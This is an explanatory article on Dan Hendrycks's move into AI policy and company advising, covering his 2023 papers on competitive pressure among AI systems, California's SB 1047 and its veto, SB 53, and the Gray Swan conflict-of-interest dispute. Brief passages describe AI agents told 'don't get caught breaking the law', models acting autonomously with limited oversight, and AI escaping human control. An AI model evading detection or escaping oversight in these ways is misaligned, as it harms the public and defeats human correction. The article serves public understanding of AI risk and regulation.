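# Dan Hendrycks's move into AI legislation and company advising: SB 1047, xAI and Scale AI

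## Why an AI safety researcher took up lobbying and company advising

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 he took up lobbying and company advising, which researchers don't usually do. CAIS's lobbying organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that helps draft and promote a bill, while the legislator who carries it is its author. Hendrycks also became safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI and, later, an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Critics saw conflicts of interest in this combination of roles, since private stakes or loyalties could sway his public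 judgment.

Before this, he was known for technical work. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel introduced the GELU, a smooth function that sets how strongly each unit in a neural network passes on its input. In 2020 he led the team that created MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects that developers used for years to compare language models. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 and founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang the same year.

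CAIS reached a wide public in May 2023 with a one-sentence call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, according to a September 2023 profile of Hendrycks in Time. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement's brevity probably helped to gather such a mixed group, but it left open what to do about the risk. Hendrycks had begun to address that question in a paper that March, and he returned to it at greater length in June.

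### The argument from competition

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection can act on any population, biological or not, whose members differ, pass on traits between generations, and spread at different rates. It argues that AI systems meet these conditions because many developers build different systems, new models build on or imitate earlier ones, and the successful designs spread furthest.

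The AIs that spread are not necessarily safe. Hendrycks imagined companies giving their AI agents different rules, some "never break the law" and others "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the looser rule has every option the stricter one has, plus a few more, so it will tend to earn more and companies will tend to prefer it. He concluded that making some AIs safe is not enough, because other developers will build ones with fewer constraints that outcompete them.

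Hendrycks saw the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then turned out to have abilities, some of them dangerous, that their developers discovered only after release. The history also fits a milder reading, in which deep learning won because it worked better and the loss of transparency was a side effect, not a deliberate shortcut. The difference may not matter much for his argument, since the better-performing systems won either way.

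Things can also go wrong without anyone being reckless. In another of his examples, leaders at war expect a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy doesn't. A rational leader might well accept the 10% risk, and everyone on both sides could die as a result.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied the argument to ordinary business. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. They wrote that an AI company that follows rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may lose out to one that doesn't. They cited OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit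 in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to focus on safety and which came to accept that it had to sell products. They granted that many people at both companies sincerely care about safety, but argued that such values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded that a failure to coordinate and stop AI races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover. That is a judgment, and a handful of industrial disasters can't show how often competition overrides safety. Rivalry played little part in two of the overview's own cases, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, which it attributes to how organisations work.

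### From the argument to law

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model much harder to misuse, but using it delays the model by three months. A company that adopts the method alone gives its rivals a three-month advantage. If each company expects the others not to adopt it, each has a strong reason to skip it, even if all of them would prefer that everyone used it. More research doesn't remove this obstacle unless it leads to safety methods that barely slow a company down. A legal duty on every developer can remove it, because careful companies then don't fall behind their rivals.

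This is roughly the case for regulation that Hendrycks and colleagues made in June 2023. They added that rules would encourage research, because companies that can't sell a product without certain safeguards have a reason to develop them. They wanted regulators to have independent staff who did not rely on any single source of expertise, such as large companies. They also wanted rules that would favour firms with higher safety standards over firms with better lawyers.

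In the March paper, Hendrycks used aviation as his model for AI rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service, and he cited a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over twenty years. The comparison is weak, as he partly conceded, because regulators wrote the aviation rules after crashes they could study. He wanted AI rules before the first catastrophe, so lawmakers would have to address failures nobody has yet seen.

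Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, made this point in a debate on SB 1047, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. He said there had been no AI Chernobyl, and that a central regulator set up in advance would hinder useful AI without adding much safety. He also doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would care about exemptions under California law. This second objection challenges the argument's logic, because a rule solves the problem of the race only among the competitors it binds.

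Hendrycks's own views make the objection harder to dismiss. He told Time that the most dangerous competition would not be between companies, and that corporate labs were "potentially a bit of a distraction". He expected militaries to drive an international arms race, and gave such a race an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that would kill all or most of humanity. A state law on commercial developers addresses the part of the problem he considered less deadly, so by his own estimate it could not be the main remedy. It could still be worth having, either because it is achievable or because it could serve as a model for larger agreements.

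### From the argument to a place inside companies

The same papers give less support to company advising. If good values can't withstand competitive pressure, an adviser who can only persuade should expect to be overruled whenever safety would cost money or cause delays.

The overview's chapter on organisations is more encouraging. It attributes some accidents to poor safety culture, and the remedies it proposes are leaders who treat safety as a real objective, staff who can raise problems without fear of retribution, and internal and external audits. An adviser whom a founder listens to might improve these things without having to end competition itself.

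Hendrycks also considered what would happen if he did not advise xAI. He told Time that he expected it to become a "top-tier" company given Musk's resources, and that he would rather be advising on how to make its systems as safe as they could be. But CAIS's newsletter had warned that a new Musk company would probably intensify competition, and after joining, Hendrycks said that the warning still stood: "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor."

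### Reasons he gave and reasons others inferred

Hendrycks's stated reasons are the danger of AI races, the hope that governments or international institutions would restrain them, and the wish to make one likely competitor safer in the meantime. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, gave much of the public explanation for the bill. In August 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global problems, that AI safety was a collective action problem. Companies left to themselves would choose money and speed, he said, so government had to step in. His argument closely matches the one in the 2023 papers.

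Critics inferred other motives. In July 2024 the technology outlet Pirate Wires suggested that Hendrycks could profit from the compliance market SB 1047 would create, through Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded. It also suggested that he could gain "outsized power" over the industry by shaping its standards, and pointed to about $10 million in grants to CAIS from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. When Hendrycks joined Scale AI that November, Fortune (2024) observed that his closeness to Musk might strengthen the company's ties to the incoming Trump administration, which is a possible motive for Scale AI but little evidence of his own.

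Pirate Wires inferred Hendrycks's motive from what he stood to gain, but cited nothing he wrote or said that shows gain was his aim. He had called for regulation in print more than a year before Gray Swan's public launch, which is some evidence against financial gain as the source of his views. The dates don't settle whether a financial stake, once he had one, could have influenced the kind of regulation he favoured.

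### The charity and the Action Fund

Section 501(c) of the American tax code has separate categories for charities and for groups that mainly lobby. Donors to a charity, or 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return lobbying may not be a substantial part of the charity's work. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), generally can't offer donors the deduction, but lobbying for its cause may be its main activity. Ball, whose think tank is a 501(c)(3), described the think tank's work in the podcast debate as educating the public and policymakers.

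CAIS operates as a charity, and the Action Fund is its 501(c)(4) affiliate. The fund's determination letter, in which the Internal Revenue Service recognises an organisation's tax status, dates from September 2023, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*. Calvin said in the podcast debate, in May 2024, that CAIS created the fund partly because policymakers kept getting in touch, among them the California state senator Scott Wiener, who became SB 1047's author. CAIS wanted a vehicle for "more direct policy work", which Calvin said a 501(c)(3) can't do. (Strictly, a charity can do some lobbying. Drafting and promoting a major bill could easily take it past the limit.)

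Accounts of the order of events differ. After Pirate Wires wrote about the fund's origins, Calvin told the outlet that CAIS created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". In its correction, Pirate Wires gave a slightly different order, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Calvin said that Wiener first published an intent bill, a short measure announcing the aim of later legislation, and then contacted the Action Fund and two other groups to help turn it into a full bill. The tax letter can't be used to tell which version is right, because Calvin dated the intent bill only to around the middle of 2023.

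In every version Wiener made the approach, although the account comes mainly from Calvin, who worked for the fund. If it is right, CAIS did not build a lobbying arm and then look for a legislator. But CAIS had spent the spring warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and such a campaign could be expected to draw inquiries from politicians.

### A turn, or an addition?

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto on the Lawfare podcast in early October.

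| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang found CAIS |
| March 2023 | Hendrycks publishes his paper on natural selection among AIs |
| May 2023 | CAIS publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| June 2023 | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside publish their overview of catastrophic risks |
| July 2023 | Musk launches xAI, with Hendrycks as safety adviser |
| September 2023 | The Action Fund has its determination letter |
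| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| July 2024 | Gray Swan launches publicly; Hendrycks says that he will divest |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | Hendrycks becomes an adviser to Scale AI for $12 a year |
| November 2026 | Hendrycks says that he no longer advises AI companies |

Hendrycks continued to do research after he took up lobbying and company advising. An interview from his time at xAI, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, covered circuit breakers, which interrupt a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output, and training that makes a model's safeguards hard to remove. The research group FAR.AI's page on him, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists a September 2025 paper on 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. The Center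 for AI Safety has also kept a technical programme. Its *Research Projects* describes work on benchmarks and methods, and excludes research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general.

Hendrycks had also worked on policy before 2023. Early in 2022 he co-wrote recommendations on AI risk for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal standards agency. One change in 2023 was his audience. Both of the 2023 papers carry a note saying that they are for a wide readership, unlike most of his writing. The larger change was that he began working through a lobbying organisation and a company post, which can affect decisions that a paper can only make recommendations about. He seems to have added this work to his research rather than replaced it, since by April 2025 a contributor's profile, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), described him as leading both "research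 and policy efforts" at CAIS while still advising xAI.

Hendrycks's concern about AI races continued after his company posts ended. On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned IPO, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) signed a public statement against the company. CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

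## What SB 1047 would have required, and how it was passed and vetoed

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to plan for catastrophes before training began, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. The bill changed so much during 2024 that many descriptions from earlier that year are out of date. The provisions below come from the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

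### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 would have covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, and their estimates had to be reasonable.

SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have become a covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would then have taken on a developer's duties.

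| Model | Origin | Operations | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | A company trains it from scratch | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Yes |
| Birch | A rival trains it from scratch later, when computing is cheaper | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | No, because it costs too little |
| Cedar | A start-up fine-tunes Aspen | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | Yes, and the start-up has the duties |

If the start-up had used only 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $15 million, Cedar would have been a "derivative" of Aspen, and Aspen's developer would have had to take Cedar into account.

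Birch may be as capable as Aspen, and it would have fallen outside the bill only because computing became cheaper. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operations threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

### What counted as critical harm

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or materially enabled it:

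- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

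The bill set no minimum number of casualties for "mass casualties". It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been in breach if its chatbot had repeated a chemistry textbook.

### The duties

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, how those tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the company would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company had to publish it, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and show the state Attorney General the full version on request.

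The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This meant stopping training and every copy of the model it controlled, while considering any critical infrastructure that relied on the model.

Before release, the bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance every year. From 2026, the company would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The wording of the auditing clause became important in the dispute over Gray Swan.

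The bill would have required developers to report to the Attorney General, within 72 hours, any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Examples include the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

The bill would have barred companies from stopping employees who wanted to take safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from punishing those who did. This protection would have applied even to concerns about models below the thresholds. It would also have extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

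The main fine would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For Aspen, that meant up to $15 million and then up to $45 million. The fine would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to comply. For companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, court orders and damages were probably the bigger threat.

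Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations. The bill also called for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature funded the work. The developers' duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

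### Who shaped it

Accounts differ on how much of the bill Hendrycks drafted. Some press reports credited him with a large role, while Calvin said that the co-sponsors gave technical advice and Wiener's office made the decisions. Both accounts could be true, since a senator's office can make every decision and still depend on outside experts to say what a sensible computing threshold would be.

The bill's history gives Calvin some support. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a copy of the official record, lists ten amended versions between March and August. Four contained amendments from Wiener as the bill's author, and five followed committee votes. The record does not show who first suggested the wording. Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, which suggests that outsiders did much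 of the work.

That remark comes from *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release issued jointly by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action on the day of the veto. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, brought young activists to the campaign. Economic Security California Action brought an argument about corporate power, and CalCompute fits its interests better than those of an AI safety group. The wider coalition included unions, Hollywood actors, more than 70 academic researchers and over 120 employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk also endorsed the bill. AI safety researchers campaigning alone would have struggled to attract such a range of supporters.

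Hendrycks left much of the public defence of the bill to Calvin. His own case was partly that it served the industry's long-term interest. In August 2024 he told the news site TechCrunch that a major safety incident would probably be the biggest obstacle to further progress. The troubles of nuclear power after Chernobyl give this some support. The argument was perhaps easier for businesses to accept than the one in his 2023 papers, which warned that careful companies would lose to careless ones.

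### The objections and the amendments

Some developers release open-source models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and change them. Developers can't recall those copies, so critics feared that requiring developers to shut models down, or holding them responsible for what others did with them, would end open-source releases. Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls. The fine-tuning rule also moved responsibility to anyone who spent heavily on altering a model.

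These changes dealt with the shutdown problem but did not fully answer the objection. A developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives, and the bill's definition of later modifications included the removal of safeguards, which a company that publishes weights has to expect someone to try. The final list of derivatives left out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, but the protocol still had to deal with the risks of fine-tuning in general, so it is hard to tell whether the drafters meant to release developers from responsibility for cheap changes.

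Earlier versions of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and people who signed false statements could be prosecuted for perjury. Critics said that nobody could give such assurance about a general-purpose technology. In August Wiener changed the standard to "reasonable care" and removed the perjury provision. Supporters told the remaining critics that the new standard did not mean certainty, and that existing law already expected AI developers to take reasonable care.

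Ordinary negligence law applies after someone has been harmed. SB 1047 would mainly have added a requirement that developers make plans and run tests beforehand. A court judging reasonable care could also have compared a developer's protocol with those of its rivals. This is close to what Hendrycks wanted in 2023, because a company that cut corners would have found it harder to defend itself if others had done better.

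After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at risk (CalChamber 2024). Other critics expected the bill's burden to entrench the largest companies. The sponsors pointed to its thresholds, which covered only developers spending more than $100 million on a model or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. OpenAI opposed the bill, which is some evidence that it would not have favored big companies. After Wiener adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions, the company said that the bill was good on balance. Start-ups below the thresholds could still have suffered indirectly if larger firms had stopped publishing model weights.

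Several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, opposed the bill, and some critics wanted a single national standard. Wiener answered that Congress was paralysed on technology and California had already led on data privacy and net neutrality. The bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it, and it would have required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies. The sponsors had the stronger argument as long as Congress did nothing, because there was no national standard for the bill to disrupt.

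The August amendments also removed the planned Frontier Model Division, which would have been a new state regulator. Instead, an existing agency would have written the rules, subject to the board's approval. This change probably helped the bill pass. But Hendrycks and his co-authors had argued in 2023 for regulators with independent expert staff, and the final bill provided less of that.

### The votes

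The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

Some reports give a different Assembly result. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, for example, gives 41 to 9. Members may add their votes after a roll call, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows that seven added an aye and seven a no later that day. The press figure was probably the count before those additions.

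Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine over the summer. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. If everyone who voted for the bill had also voted to override, the Senate would have had enough votes, but the Assembly would have been six short. The veto stood.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of the risks they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

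Newsom vetoed the bill but accepted much of its sponsors' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". His veto therefore did not endorse the view that the risks were imaginary or that only the federal government should address them.

The point about small models was a good one. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading systems on many tests. By the company's account, its final training run cost less than $6 million. The model was not necessarily dangerous, but it showed that a highly capable model could be trained cheaply, and the bill's fixed dollar floor would have excluded such models. This was a reason to change the floor or cover more models, but it doesn't explain why the largest ones should have been exempt in the meantime.

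His objection about high-risk settings is weaker. It makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring decisions, where the danger depends on what an organisation uses the software for. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, where most people may use it for harmless tasks. The bill's duties concerned that kind of capability, so the setting would have been a poor guide to which models needed testing.

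Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The tests and incident reports that SB 1047 required would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Wiener also complained that Newsom's office had not raised its concerns while there was time to amend the bill. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the technology industry's influence. Newsom opened his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but that is weak evidence of why he vetoed the bill.

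Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest developers. Basing rules on size was evidently not enough to make him reject a bill. SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047, and it drew on a report from experts he had convened after the veto, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

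### What later became law

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for the larger developers |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
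| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 kept the parts of SB 1047 that make companies disclose what they are doing, but dropped most of the parts that could have stopped them from doing it. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but can largely decide how demanding it is. SB 53 therefore does less to address the race that worried Hendrycks, because a company that promises little can still move faster than one that promises a lot. Customers and journalists can now compare those promises, however.

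New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final act kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the same as SB 1047's, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

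Newsom signed two later bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

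California's new AI laws regulate who may audit AI and on what terms. SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an auditor each year. The new laws don't include that requirement, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* makes them sound closer to SB 1047 than they are. They do create a public system for deciding who is qualified to audit AI, which SB 1047 left to later regulations.

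The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. Its sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. People from Hendrycks's circle were still involved, including Calvin, who had moved to Encode and campaigned for the bill there, and Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author on the 2023 overview, who co-founded the Secure AI Project. The fund therefore seems to have influenced SB 53 mainly through SB 1047 and the people who had worked on it. The fund probably had no formal role in the two later auditing laws. Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* reported that state senator Jerry McNerney wrote one of them, SB 813. The best-known supporter of both laws was OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047.

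## The Gray Swan dispute and Hendrycks's decision to divest

Gray Swan, an AI security company that Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California Assembly. Its two products were Shade, a tool that attacks an AI model to find its weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist such attacks. Hendrycks owned part of the company and had testified for the bill two weeks earlier. By 17 July, critics online were accusing him of a conflict of interest.

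Pirate Wires published the fullest version of the charge that Friday. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Brandon Gorrell (2024) argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped to create. SB 1047 would require outside audits of large models, and auditors would need data on how a model behaved under testing. Shade could collect such data, so developers would have a reason to buy it, and Hendrycks would gain as a part-owner of Gray Swan. Gorrell also thought that if Gray Swan's tools became the usual way to show that a model was safe, the company would largely decide what "safe" meant.

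### What the audit clause required

Early versions of SB 1047 contained only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made audits compulsory, as its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), explains. Wiener accepted the change at a hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The legislature then rewrote the audit clause twice more.

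| Version | What developers would have needed | From | Standard for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2024 | No compulsory audit | – | Optional state accreditation |
| 20 June | A certificate of compliance before using or releasing a model | 2028 | Accreditation by the planned Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July | A yearly audit of compliance | 2028 | "Best practices for auditors" |
| Final text, August | A yearly audit of compliance | 2026 | Best practices and binding state rules |

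This history makes it less likely that Hendrycks designed the bill to create work for auditors. The committee presented the audit requirement as its own amendment, although a co-sponsor could have suggested it privately. The 3 July version, dated the day after Hendrycks testified, also reduced auditors' power by letting developers release a model without an auditor's certificate.

The June version probably explains an error in the article. Gorrell first wrote that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors, and Pirate Wires corrected this to say that the bill "allows third-party audits". The correction is too weak, since the July text required a yearly audit from 2028. (The article's other correction concerned the order in which Wiener contacted CAIS and the Action Fund.)

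### Hendrycks's first replies

Hendrycks had answered his critics two days before the article appeared. He compared the bill's audits to those of the accounting firm PwC. He said an auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", and would not judge whether the testing was good enough.

Much of the clause supports him, because an accounting firm could do most of the work it describes. In the California Legislature's July text of SB 1047, the auditor had to assess the developer's steps to comply, report any breaches and examine internal controls, such as whether senior staff had real responsibility for compliance.

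But the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, and some of its duties were about quality. For example, a developer's safety protocol had to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. If a company promised to ask its model ten questions about nerve agents and then did so, the kind of auditor Hendrycks described would be satisfied, but one who followed the section as written would also have to judge whether ten questions were enough. The later "reasonable care" standard still required a judgment about the testing.

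In another reply, Hendrycks said that it was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan to offer these audits, and that as an adviser he took no part in any such work. Gorrell called the replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He pointed out that Hendrycks had denied only a plan, and that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", not just an adviser. The objection about the title is stronger, because someone who advises on strategy would normally have a say in which markets the company enters, while companies can't do much more than state their plans.

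### Where the money could have come from

Gorrell's main answer to Hendrycks was that Gray Swan didn't need to be the auditor and could instead sell developers the testing tools they would want in their safety protocols. The bill supports this more strongly than Gorrell's article did, because the demand for testing didn't depend on the audits. Developers would have had to test their models before release, and the July text didn't delay that duty. Outsiders also had to be able to repeat the tests, and a tool that runs standard attacks and records the results would be useful for that.

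Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government to work on safeguards and measure "offensive cyber capability", one of the dangers that SB 1047 addressed.

Still, the bill's audit and testing clauses did not require a developer to buy Gray Swan's products. Developers had to hire an auditor, but they could have written their own tests. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, later summarised the critics' charge as a claim that the bill would make companies use auditing tools. Gray Swan would also have had competitors. METR, a nonprofit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety testing, sent its policy director to the June hearing to answer technical questions for Wiener.

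There would have been very few customers at first. According to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models of the time were at roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold, and Wiener told the hearing that, as far as he knew, no existing model was large enough to be covered. But a few rich customers can matter a lot to a start-up. If five developers each spent $2 million a year on outside testing tools, the $10 million total would be trivial to Google's parent company, Alphabet, but about sixty times the value of Gray Swan's British contract.

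For the same reason, stock prices are weak evidence of what the bill was worth to Gray Swan. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported SB 1047, noted that four large AI-related stocks rose by an average of about 0.5% after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. He argued from this that the bill would not have devastated the industry. A compliance market big enough to transform Gray Swan would still have been far too small to affect those prices.

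Hendrycks therefore had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because he was promoting a bill that could plausibly have made his shares more valuable, though any gain was uncertain and some years away. The timing made this worse, because Gray Swan was still in stealth mode when he testified on 2 July. Gorrell did not report whether Hendrycks had told legislators about his stake.

### The decision to divest

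On 25 July, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) said in a statement that it had no position on SB 1047, would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and would never become a compliance auditing company. It added that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. He posted the same news on X.

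The promises about auditing did not fully address Gorrell's charge, which was mostly about testing tools. Gray Swan also said its business model did not depend on the bill, since it wanted to serve AI developers of every size. That is believable, because companies want to protect their chatbots from attack whether or not a law requires it. But a product for all developers would also be sold to the few the bill covered.

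Divesting was a better answer because, without shares, Hendrycks would no longer gain from Gray Swan's growth, whatever the company chose to sell. He seems to have followed through. When he joined Scale AI in November 2024, he said in a statement quoted by Goldman, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." That is his own account, but it would have been risky to say if he still held the shares.

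Gray Swan did not say in its statement who would receive the shares, or whether Hendrycks would sell them or give them away. If he sold them, he may have made money from a stake he held while campaigning for the bill. If he gave them to a colleague or a charity he controlled, he might still have cared about their value. He is unlikely to have gained from the last change to the audit clause, which brought the start date forward from 2028 to 2026. The legislature made that change in August, after he had announced that he would divest.

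Some accounts of this episode cite a much larger figure of about $20 million. After the veto, Alexander wrote that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" after "trolls" accused him of a conflict of interest. He later corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million referred to xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down. The figure rests on Hendrycks's word. He told Time in 2023 that he held no equity in xAI, which fits his account but doesn't confirm that he was offered $20 million.

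Several of Alexander's readers objected to the word "trolls". One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the critics may have been pointing out a real conflict of interest. Another wrote that Hendrycks was "caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then gave up his stake. Hendrycks did divest only after the criticism began, though he acted quickly once it had. But the phrase implies that he had already taken something, and there is no evidence that he had made money from the bill. He should probably have divested before he testified, or at least disclosed his stake.

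### Influence without shares

Gorrell's charge about power is harder to settle, because influence over safety standards doesn't require equity. Hendrycks still advised Gray Swan and ran CAIS, which designs tests for AI models. If developers and auditors came to rely on those tests, his views would affect which models passed.

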